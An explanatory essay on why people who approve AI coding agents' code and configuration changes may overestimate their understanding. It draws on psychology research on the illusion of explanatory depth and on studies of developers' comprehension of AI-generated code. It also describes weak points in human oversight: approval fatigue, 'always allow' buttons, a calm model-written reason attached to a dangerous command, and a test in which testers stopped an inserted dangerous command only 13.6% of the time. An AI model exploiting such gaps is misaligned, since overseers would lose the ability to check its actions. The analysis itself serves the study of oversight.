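# Overconfidence in People Who Approve Code and Configuration Changes Proposed by AI

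## What people approve when an AI agent proposes a change

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks in several steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents stop at certain points and wait for a person, the approver, to accept or reject what they propose. Companies that use agents often count this decision as a safety check, but it only works if the approver can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Approvers may believe they understand a change better than they do.

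Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop an online shop's checkout from failing when the database responds slowly. The agent proposes editing one line of a settings file to raise the retry limit from 3 to 10. The limit sets how many times a service can repeat a failed request, so the service could now make up to eleven attempts, including the original, instead of four. Any programmer can read the edited line in a second or two.

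The effect of that line depends on the rest of the system. In this shop, the web page calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls the database. The page and both services read the same settings file, and all three retry failed requests. When the database keeps failing, the stock service tries four times before it reports a failure to the order service. The order service also tries up to four times, and each try sets off four attempts on the database, for a total of 16. The web page does the same one level up, so a single customer click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, gives the same figure as a reason not to retry at several levels. Under the new limit, one click can produce up to 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 attempts.

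The edited line does not show how many services use the file or whether the setting counts retries or attempts, and both affect the total. If only one of the three services uses the file, the maximum is 11 × 4 × 4 = 176. If the setting counts attempts rather than retries, the maximum rises from 27 to 1,000. A high limit is not always harmful, because extra retries help with brief, random faults and seldom reach the maximum. The danger arises when the database fails because it is overloaded. Google gives the example of a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later on top of the new traffic, so 200 requests fail in the next second and 300 in the one after that. The retries may eventually crash the servers.

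### Diffs, permission prompts and plans

The approver could meet this proposal as a finished diff, as a permission prompt or as part of a plan.

A diff shows the lines that a change adds, removes or alters. Approvers usually read it in a pull request, which is a request to merge finished work into a shared codebase, alongside a written description and automated test results. The work already exists, and the approver can leave it and come back. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which examined fixes for slow software submitted by coding agents, gives a rough idea of how long decisions take. The median accepted fix waited 1.2 hours for a decision and the median rejected one waited 24.3 hours; 49% of acceptances came within the first hour. These are elapsed times, and approvers probably spent only a small part of them reading. Some rejections involved no human decision, because the agent Devin closes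 its own requests after a period of inactivity.

The consequences of a merged diff can be harder to undo than the diff itself. Version control keeps the old file, so anyone can restore the old value in a minute. But according to Google, an overloaded service may stay overloaded even after traffic falls to a level it used to handle, because retries keep it busy. Engineers may then have to cut traffic drastically until the retries stop.

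A permission prompt appears mid-task and covers one action. Here it might show a command that writes the value 10 into the live settings and restarts the three services. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, most of them command by command. The prompt usually shows the raw command on a single line, and some products show little more than a request to allow the action. When a prompt includes a reason, the model often writes it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a calm, model-written reason for a dangerous command in its list of awkward cases. Its remedy is for the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its commands, to put its own warning above the agent's words.

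Unlike a code reviewer, someone who approves an action has to predict the effects of something that has not happened yet and may never leave a trace in the code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Approvers typically seem to decide within seconds, though measured decision times for single prompts are hard to find. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Anthropic, writing about its own coding agent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. A click can also approve more than the action on the screen, because many products offer an "always allow" button that lets later actions of the same type run without a prompt.

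Some actions that people approve are far harder to undo than others. Anthropic graded harm from agent sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the developer's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database that real customers depend on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Prompts for actions at opposite ends of the scale can look much alike, which is why Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back.

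In plan approval, the approver reads a description of what the agent intends to do before it starts, perhaps "make checkout more tolerant of slow database responses by adjusting timeouts and retries, then run the tests". The plan may not specify the number of retries, such as 10. Wang and colleagues describe this as trading fine detail for readability. Some products make up for the lost detail with a later check; Devin, for instance, asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished pull request. A 300-word plan takes a minute or two to read, and much longer if the approver compares it with the existing code. Rejecting it wastes only the planning, since nothing has changed yet. Accepting it can leave a consequential choice, such as the number of retries, to be made later without anyone checking it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests,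 though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a danger.

### Understanding, confidence and outcomes

Felt understanding is how well a person believes they understand something, which researchers usually assess by asking for a rating. Measured understanding is how well the person does on a test, such as finding planted errors or answering questions. An approver might rate their understanding of the retry change at 6 out of 7 but be unable to say how many attempts could reach the database. Many figures in this field cover only felt understanding. For example, 73% of the 115 practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they fully understood what their agents do, but the survey included no test, so we can't tell from it how many were right.

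Confidence is how sure an approver is of a particular judgement, such as "I am 90% sure that this change is safe." It often rises and falls with how well the approver feels they understand the change, but an approver who cannot follow a change may still be confident in it because the tests passed. Overconfidence means confidence higher than performance warrants.

A proposal counts as bad if the approver would reject it after learning its full effects. The table shows an invented example of 100 proposals, 10 of which are bad.

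| | Approver rejects | Approver accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad proposals | 6 (caught) | 4 (let through) |
| 90 good proposals | 9 (false alarms) | 81 (rightly accepted) |

The base rate is the share of all proposals that are bad, here 10%. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the approver rejects, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of good proposals that the approver rejects, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The catch rate and false alarm rate are not very informative on their own, because an approver who rejected everything would have a 100% catch rate but stop all useful work.

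This approver decided correctly on 87 of 100 proposals. If they felt 95% sure on average, they were overconfident by 8 percentage points. Someone who accepted all 100 proposals without reading them would have been right 90 times but caught none of the 10 bad ones. So when bad proposals are rare, a long record of correct approvals is weak evidence of good judgement, though it may still feel like strong evidence to the approver.

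### Three ways to approve a bad change

Suppose the retry change goes through and the database collapses that evening. The log records that somebody pressed "approve" but not what that person was thinking, and there are at least three possibilities.

An approver may not have looked at the change, perhaps because it was one of thirty requests that afternoon and they wanted to get back to work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention after many requests. Software design can also lead people to approve changes they haven't seen. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes interfaces that keep a single slot for the "current request", so when several are open, an answer can apply to one the person never saw. An approver who hasn't looked at a change has no view of it. They may trust the agent too much, but that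 is different from overestimating their own understanding of the change.

An approver may also read the changed line, realise that they do not know which services share the file, and accept the change anyway because finding out would take an hour. This seems to be common. Half of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers know that they do not fully understand the code, so their confidence may match their understanding quite well, and the fault lies in their decision to approve it anyway.

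The remaining possibility, and the only one that counts as overconfidence, is that the approver misunderstood the change but felt sure about it. They read the line, thought "ten tries instead of three, so a slower failure now and then and fewer lost orders", and saw nothing left to check. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives a reason to expect this with AI-written changes in particular. A programmer who alters unfamiliar code by hand must first work out what it does, and if they fail, the result usually doesn't work. A reviewer can approve an agent's change that has already passed its tests without working this out, in the mistaken belief that they understand it. The argument probably overstates how reliably writing code by hand exposed misunderstandings, since programmers have always shipped code that worked for reasons they had wrong. Still, writing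 code provides some test of understanding that pressing a button to approve it does not.

The distinction matters because the same remedy will not work for all three. Fewer requests may help a person who has stopped reading. A person who knows they don't understand the change can use more information or ask a colleague who knows the system. A person who already feels sure has little reason to do either.

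Catch rates don't show why people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic had an outside firm insert one dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped it only 13.6% of the time. The firm recorded whether each tester approved the command. That result shows how weak the check was, but not how many testers never read the command, how many read it and were confused, and how many thought it was harmless. To find out, a study would need to record some sign of attention, test what people understood, and have them rate their confidence before they learn the outcome.

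The failures also reinforce one another. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of AI-era review from programmers' posts and articles. In that theory, reviewers skim because there is more code to review. Even those who try to judge a change find it hard, because no human author ever formed the reasons behind it. Polished code also lowers reviewers' guard, so they read less closely. If polished code does have this effect, an early impression of having understood the code can cause inattention, which a researcher who sees only a quick approval could easily blame on fatigue. The theory remains untested, and its sources include vendors and enthusiastic early adopters.

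### Why the question grew in 2025 and 2026

Programmers approved changes they misunderstood long before AI, but agents now give them more to review. In September 2026, more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the main site where developers host shared code, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). People read no faster than before, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

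Some vendors have begun to automate smaller approval decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. This removes many of the prompts that wear people down and leaves them with fewer, weightier decisions. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A new retry limit on a live checkout would be one such change.

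## Why people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms

People tend to think they can explain how things like zippers, toilets and bicycles work in more depth than they can. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. An approver who reads "ten tries instead of three" and sees nothing left to check is making the same mistake. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described the illusion in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), and most later experiments copy or adapt their procedure.

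### Rozenblit and Keil's procedure

Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale by reading examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, so that everyone would mean roughly the same thing by a low, medium or high rating. They then rated their understanding of how 48 items work, including a can opener and a zipper.

For four of these items, participants next wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next (described in Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011, *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*) later ran the procedure with a manual air pump and asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. Finally, participants read an expert's explanation. They re-rated their understanding after writing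 and after answering the question. After reading the expert's explanation, they gave two ratings, one for how well they had understood the item beforehand and one for how well they understood it now.

Each stage gives people different evidence of how well they understand the mechanism. When they write an explanation, they find out whether they can produce the causal chain at all. The question draws their attention to a link they may have skipped without noticing, and the expert's text includes parts they may never have thought to mention.

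People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Gaviria and Corredor report that other researchers later calculated the drop in Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies as a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, or about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the ratings before explaining were higher than the average afterward. Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, used nearly the original instructions with about 70 students and 12 household devices. The average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40, from just above the middle of the scale to just below it.

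Rozenblit and Keil also tried the method on facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. The drop disappeared for procedures and was much smaller for facts and plots, which is the main reason to treat the illusion as more specific than general overconfidence. Someone trying to name a capital city usually finds out at once whether they can, but a rough idea of a mechanism comes to mind quickly, without any sign of how much is missing. The contrast with stories is the least certain, because Ethan Meyers did find the illusion for familiar film plots in his University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*. Like Rozenblit and Keil, he found none for common procedures.

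### Proposed causes

People may mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. When asked how a stapler works, its owner thinks more readily of what it is for and how to use it than of its springs. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood the workings of 41 devices. They randomly assigned half of the students to see a picture of each device as a whole, and the other half to see it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open. The average rating was 5.37 with whole devices and 4.22 with exposed parts, and the difference appeared for every device except a spray bottle. Because the assignment was random, the two groups presumably knew about the same amount, and the pictures changed how well they felt they understood the devices. In a second experiment, Zemla and Corral replaced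 the pictures with true-or-false questions and gave no feedback on the answers. Students who answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding of devices lower than those who answered questions about functions.

Confusing what something is for with how it works cannot fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose. The overestimate was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion played only a small part.

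Rozenblit and Keil gave more weight to visible parts. A person looking at a device can see how some of it fits together and may mistake this for their own knowledge, although much of the information is in the object and is lost when they look away. People gave higher first ratings of their understanding for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so people may simply understand them better. They used pictures that changed only what people could see of a device, and exposing the parts lowered the ratings. Perhaps a few familiar parts reassure people and many unfamiliar ones unsettle them, but neither study tested this.

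A bicycle's parts are almost all visible, but when Rebecca Lawson tested whether people could draw or recognise the correct arrangement of the pedals, chain and frame, most of them, and many of the experts, got it wrong. Some drew the chain around both wheels, which would stop the bicycle from steering. A person can make that mistake and still ride to work every day. Lawson's result is valuable because it measures knowledge directly instead of relying on what people say about their own understanding. Such mistakes can last for years because riding a bicycle, or noticing that the chain has come off, takes much less knowledge than explaining how a bicycle works.

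Mechanisms also have several levels, and understanding one level can feel like understanding them all. Most people know that pressing a toilet's handle releases water from the tank, and that this water empties the bowl. Fewer could explain that in many toilets the rush of water fills a bent pipe behind the bowl and starts a siphon, which pulls out the rest of the bowl's contents. The first explanation is correct and feels complete. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes the same error in physics learners, who assume that if they grasp a phenomenon they observe, they also understand the mechanism underneath.

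These errors could persist because people rarely have to give a full explanation. Anyone who retells a film soon notices a hole in the plot, but hardly anyone ever has to explain how a zipper works. People also don't seem to test themselves unprompted. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which people considered whether they could explain an object "in a step-by-step, causally connected manner". This reduced their overconfidence more than a general instruction to reflect carefully on how the object works, but it was less effective when the quoted words were left out.

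People can also feel they understand something better because others understand it. In experiments that Zemla and Corral review, people believed they understood a phenomenon better after hearing that scientists understood it, and they rated their own understanding higher when they had access to the internet. People may also overestimate their understanding of things they think they ought to know. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as object-oriented programming (a common way of organising code), but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Gaviria and Corredor suggest that people judge their understanding partly by what someone like them should know, but their evidence is mixed. In their earlier work, people overestimated their understanding more when they thought a topic was more desirable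 to understand. In their 2024 experiment, with 255 students and topics from national history, desirability had no direct effect.

That experiment also tested whether the illusion grows when people's minds are busy. Some students had to remember dot patterns and strings of syllables and answer under time pressure while they made their first ratings. This had no direct effect on the size of the illusion. In later exploratory analyses, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, and those who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer showed a smaller one. These are correlations between people, so they don't show that distraction makes anyone overrate their understanding. Giving approvers fewer requests might therefore not reduce their overconfidence, even if it makes them more attentive.

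### What a lower rating shows

All this rests largely on one observation, that people rate their understanding of a mechanism lower after explaining it than before. The lower second rating doesn't necessarily mean that the first was too high.

Regression to the mean is the easiest alternative explanation to set aside. An extreme first measurement tends to be followed by a less extreme one, because chance helped make the first one extreme. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, notes that regression explains some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate it, and that researchers disagree about how much it explains. Regression would inflate the illusion of explanatory depth if researchers picked the items that each person had rated highest. Wilson and Marsh chose the devices in advance, so chance should have raised some second ratings and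 lowered others without moving the average much. Regression could still mislead researchers who single out the most confident participants and report how far their ratings fell.

Another worry is that people tend to give higher answers the first time someone asks them about themselves. To check this, a study needs a group that rates twice and explains nothing in between. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) included such a group in two of its three experiments, and had its members type a description of a bedroom instead. Everyone else explained one item and then re-rated all six items on their list, including the five they had not explained.

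| Experiment | What people re-rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (devices) | The item they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| | Items they did not explain | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 (devices) | The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| | Items they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| | All items, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 (devices, nature, policy) | The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
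| | Items they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| | All items, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Copying text about a bedroom also lowered ratings, by about half as much as explaining did in the second experiment. Subtracting that drop leaves small decreases for the explained item on the 7-point scale: 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. Meyers and colleagues note that control groups in earlier studies usually showed no drop, and that rating twice cannot explain why the illusion is missing for some kinds of knowledge. Their participants also explained only one item each, while Rozenblit and Keil's explained four. Even so, a study without a control group probably overstates the effect of explaining.

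More surprisingly, ratings also fell in the rows for unexplained items. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also claimed to know less about how snow forms. This should not happen if explaining lowers ratings only by exposing gaps in people's knowledge of the thing they explained. Wilson and Marsh had each student explain six devices and then re-rate six others, and found a larger drop for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. The size of that difference is uncertain because students always re-rated the unexplained devices last, after struggling through six explanations, and there was no comparison group that explained nothing. The evidence that the loss of confidence spreads is stronger, since Meyers and colleagues found it in all three experiments.

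People may be reasoning sensibly that if they overrated their understanding of zippers, they probably overrated their understanding of snow too. Or the failure may simply have made them less confident, so that they would now give lower ratings to almost anything, including things they understand well. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. In his thesis, Meyers argues that explaining something exposes gaps in people's understanding of it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. His best evidence comes from using ChatGPT to score the quality of the explanations. The further someone's explanation fell short of the understanding they had claimed, the more they lowered their rating, but only for the item they had explained. Wilson and Marsh likewise found that the quality of an explanation affected ratings of explained devices but not of the others.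 A purely general loss of confidence would not produce that pattern, so at least part of the drop seems to reflect gaps that people really found.

In the thesis, however, the illusion vanished when Meyers added common procedures to the items in the same design. The drop evidently depends on what else people are rating, so it is risky to treat its size as a fixed property of how people understand devices.

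Silk-Eglit and Kurtz objected that people may read the scale differently the second time. When first asked how well they understand a zipper, people may think of what it does. After writing out a causal chain, they may realise that the question is about parts and forces, and rate their knowledge of those instead. Both ratings could then be accurate. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told some of their 83 students from the start to rate their knowledge of each object's physical workings. With that instruction, the drop in ratings disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. Adam Alter and colleagues also found a smaller illusion when they asked how the parts of a pen enable it to work, instead of how a pen works.

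But clearer wording does not always remove the drop. In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues told people before both ratings to consider whether they could say precisely how each step causes the next, and ratings still fell more among those who explained something than among those who copied text. Zemla and Corral add that the classic procedure shows people a detailed mechanistic explanation before they rate anything, so anyone who still answers in terms of function has misjudged their own knowledge, not just misread the question.

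This objection matters less for approvers than for the psychology. Approvers ask themselves privately whether they understand a change, and nobody clarifies the question. If they answer by recalling what the change is for, they may be right about its purpose and approve it without understanding how it works. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013) suggests that this feeling of understanding can survive further thought. People lowered their ratings of how well they understood a policy after explaining in detail how it would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it. An approver could likewise have good reasons for wanting more retries and never ask how the retries add up.

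Heck (2026) points out in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that every causal explanation is incomplete, since a complete one would have to cover every variable and condition in the system. Nobody fully understands a zipper by that standard, let alone an online shop. An approver only needs to understand a change well enough to foresee the effects that would alter the decision. For the retry limit, this means knowing roughly how many attempts could reach a struggling database, but not how the database stores its rows.

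A 7-point rating cannot show whether someone meets that standard. No particular number is the right rating for a person who can explain half of a mechanism, so a fall from 4 to 3 shows that people changed their minds but not that 3 is more accurate. The lower rating after a failed explanation could even be an overcorrection. To establish overconfidence, a researcher also needs a measure of performance, such as Lawson's bicycle drawings or a score for each explanation. Evidence of that kind supports the claim that people often know less about mechanisms than they suppose, but it is much less informative about the size of the gap.

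### From household devices to code

Participants in these experiments rated their understanding of household devices, natural phenomena, policies and historical events, but not of code. Applying the findings to people who approve code and configuration changes is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some of the proposed causes of overconfidence than for others.

Of these causes, confusing function with mechanism seems the most likely to affect people who approve AI proposals. An agent's proposal usually states its purpose, so the approver learns what the change is for before reading it. "Make checkout more tolerant of slow responses" is easy to understand and may be true, but it leaves out how a failed request travels through three services, which is the part that can bring down the database.

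The confusion of levels carries over for a similar reason. A programmer can understand a line of code as a line, as part of a function, as part of a service and as part of a running system under load. In the retry example, the approver fully and correctly understands the line but mistakenly assumes that this understanding extends to the system. Programmers may be more prone to this mistake than outsiders, who would find even the line obscure and so have no reason to feel sure.

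The evidence on visible parts may apply differently to large and small diffs. A long diff full of unfamiliar functions resembles Zemla and Corral's pictures of dismantled devices, and may well lower an approver's confidence. A one-line diff resembles their pictures of whole devices, because it shows something simple and familiar while the mechanism that determines the outcome is elsewhere. If the comparison holds, approvers would overestimate their understanding most for small changes with distant effects, while large changes would at least look as difficult as they are.

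Approvers also rarely have to explain a change, so they have few chances to discover that they understand it less well than they thought. A reviewer may have to justify a comment to a colleague, but a person answering a permission prompt only has to choose yes or no. Approvers can usually get the knowledge they lack from the codebase, a colleague or the agent itself, and the studies of internet access suggest that people can mistake information they have access to for knowledge of their own.

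Professional experience may not protect reviewers from this overconfidence. Fisher and Keil found that graduates overrated their understanding of topics in their own fields, including object-oriented programming, which makes this the result closest to programming in this literature. But explaining a general concept is a different task from predicting what a particular change will do. Having a degree in a subject is also different from working in it every day, because working programmers are corrected when their predictions about code turn out wrong, while graduates thinking back on old coursework are not.

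The strongest reasons to doubt that this finding applies to code are that approvers can look at the code and run it. People in the laboratory explained devices from memory, so some of their failures were failures of recall. An approver has the diff on the screen and can usually open the surrounding files. An approver can also test their understanding, rather than rely on a feeling of it, by changing a value, running the program and seeing whether a prediction comes true. Nobody in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments could test a theory of the zipper this way.

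Code also resembles a procedure, and people judge their knowledge of procedures well. A short script that copies three files and deletes a fourth is a list of steps, like a recipe, and an approver who reads it may understand it about as well as they think they do. The comparison is limited because the procedures in the experiments were routines such as cooking pasta, which most people have done themselves, while an approver has often never carried out the steps an agent proposes. The steps may also trigger a mechanism that they don't describe, as when one edited setting makes three services retry at once.

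How much these differences help depends on what approvers do. Running the code corrects a false belief only if someone runs it under conditions that would expose the error. A test with a healthy database would never trigger the extra retries, and an approver who feels sure may not think to test with a failing database. At a permission prompt, there may be no result to look at yet. The inference is therefore weakest for a short, self-contained piece of code that the approver traces or runs, and strongest for a change whose effects depend on parts of the system that the approver doesn't see or test.

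A direct test would be fairly simple to build from the existing designs. Programmers would rate how well they understood a proposed change, explain step by step what it would do to the running system, answer a question such as how many attempts could reach the database, and rate themselves again. A control group would do the same but copy out unrelated text instead of explaining the change, as in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. Letting half of each group run the code would show whether access to a working system shrinks the illusion. The answers would matter more than the change in ratings, because they would show whether the programmers who felt sure were right.

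## What developers understand of code they accepted but did not write

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to such a test. Researchers asked programmers questions about code that an AI system had helped them produce, or had them look for errors in it. Some also asked the programmers how well they thought they understood the code. Most of the experiments found that people understood this code less well than code they had written themselves. This makes people more overconfident only if their estimate of their own understanding falls by less than their measured understanding.

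### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured both in the same people. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each received three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one alone and another with an AI chat. For the remaining one, they only read the description and later saw a solution they had not written. Because everyone worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), differences in programming skill between groups could not explain the results. The researchers also varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition.

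Participants did not know that a test of understanding would follow, because knowing might have made them study the code unusually hard. After a participant's two solutions had passed the researchers' tests, the experimenter planted four errors in each, and five in a solution the participant had not seen. The experimenter might change a plus to a minus, reverse a condition, or make a number off by one. The code still compiled, so participants had to find the errors by following the logic, with only the task description to help them.

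| | Self-written | Generated with AI chat | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Adjusted time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found errors that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Average rating of own understanding (1–5) | 4.7 | 4.3 | not asked |

The adjusted times come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in people, tasks and order. People needed about 22% less time per error in their own code than in generated code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be tiny or substantial. The difference between generated and unseen code is much clearer, with people needing 52% less time per error in generated code. They evidently learned a good deal about the generated code by writing prompts, reading the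 answers and fitting them into a program.

Memory probably accounts for some of the gap between self-written and generated code. People may notice that a line they typed has changed without thinking through the logic, and participants said they found most of the errors in their own code this way. An approver reading a new change has no correct version to remember, so the gap may overstate the difference in understanding that would matter for approval.

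### Whether people noticed the difference

Before anyone mentioned planted errors, 33 of the participants rated how well they understood each of their two solutions. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and 3 rated the generated code higher.

Many of the 18 may have been right to see no difference. With four errors to find in each solution, a gap of 8.5 percentage points amounts to about a third of one error per person, so many participants could have done equally well on both. The scale also left little room to report a difference, because 24 of the 33 gave their own code the top rating. Anyone who felt they understood the generated code fully, and their own even better, could not show that in their ratings.

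The ratings were also informative. A rating one point higher was associated with about 20% less time per error, after adjusting for programming experience and self-rated coding skill. This estimate is imprecise too, with an interval from about 1% to 35%, but it is in the same direction as the 12 to 3 split among those who did report a difference. Both results are evidence against the claim that developers have no idea how well they understand generated code.

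The ratings can't show whether people felt too sure overall, because the link between ratings and speed would have been just as strong if every participant had rated their understanding one point too high. On average, people missed a fifth of the errors in generated code, and 27 of the 33 had rated their understanding of it at 4 or 5. As with the ratings of household devices, there is no correct rating to compare these with. If participants had predicted how many of the errors they would find, comparing their predictions with their results would have shown whether they were overconfident.

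In the interviews afterwards, all participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. By then the researchers had shown them which errors they had missed and explained the purpose of the study, so their answers are weak evidence of how they felt when they accepted the code. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described this as "tests pass, zap, done" and left the rest to their future self. These ten seem to have known that they had not looked closely, so they were inattentive or took a deliberate risk rather than being overconfident.

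In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) likewise found that developers have some awareness of the understanding they have lost. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Half worked with a coding agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then rated their understanding of their own program and answered up to 12 questions about it, seeing only the code quoted in the questions.

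Agent users averaged about 67% on these questions and chatbot users about 84%. Agent users also rated their understanding lower. Across both groups, the ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in test scores, which is respectable for a single five-point question. An approver's feeling of understanding is therefore some evidence of actual understanding, but it can't replace a test.

The students' finished games were a poorer guide to how well they understood their code than their own impressions were. Students who had done better on an initial web-development quiz produced more accurate games when they used the chatbot. With the agent, strong and weak students produced similarly accurate games even though the weak ones understood less of their code, so a manager could not have told them apart by their games.

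### What the tests measured

The loss depends heavily on the type of question. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, it was largest when students had to pick which of two equivalent snippets came from their own program. Agent users got 59% of these right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while chatbot users got 96%. On questions about the purpose of a piece of code, agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86%.

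When students were asked how the game would behave if a given piece of code changed, the gap all but disappeared, with agent users scoring 74% and chatbot users 75%. Of the questions asked, this is the closest to an approver's job. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves even if they don't learn the code. The second explanation would be encouraging for approval, but the evidence for it is weak. Each student answered at most three such questions, and the data are also consistent with a true gap of 15 points in either direction. The changes were also local, such as renaming a page element while the rest of the code still used the old name.

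Tests of memory are less relevant to approvers because they can usually look at the code. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) let participants consult their programs while answering questions about them. The 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, completed one task with any AI tools they liked and one without. An AI model then wrote up to nine questions about each person's code, such as where the program adds up the length of each game or why the participant had chosen a certain approach. The researchers threw out trivial or meaningless questions and graded the answers by hand.

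The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. Each task had about eight usable questions, so the typical participant got roughly one wrong with AI and none wrong without. Participants with AI also got much further in the task, with a median completeness of 84 out of 100 compared with 35 without AI, so their questions covered larger and more finished programs. Their lower scores could be partly due to the amount of code rather than who wrote it. This distinction matters little to an approver, since agents tend to produce more code than a person would in the same time.

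Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested general knowledge instead. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and had them complete two short tasks with it. A random half could use an AI chat that saw their code and could write full solutions. Everybody then took a 14-question quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, where the study originated, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. (The gap in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, works out at 15%.)

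The quiz covered the library rather than the participants' own programs, so someone could have fully understood their own solution and still scored badly. But approvers need this kind of general knowledge to notice what a change leaves out. The groups differed most on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose errors, and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice. The median participant without AI had to resolve three errors while coding, compared with one for the median participant with AI.

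Here too, people seem to have sensed that they learned less with AI. Those who worked without it reported learning more, and some AI users said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said so after the quiz, which may have revealed those gaps. The ratings in the studies by Oertel and Balepur are better evidence of self-knowledge because participants gave them before the test.

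Two smaller studies found no clear difference. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they worked about twice as fast on the first subtask and passed more tests. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.59). Everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same codebase. This extra familiarity should have raised their scores with Copilot, so it may have hidden a loss of understanding. Consistent with the scores, 10 of the 15 said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application.

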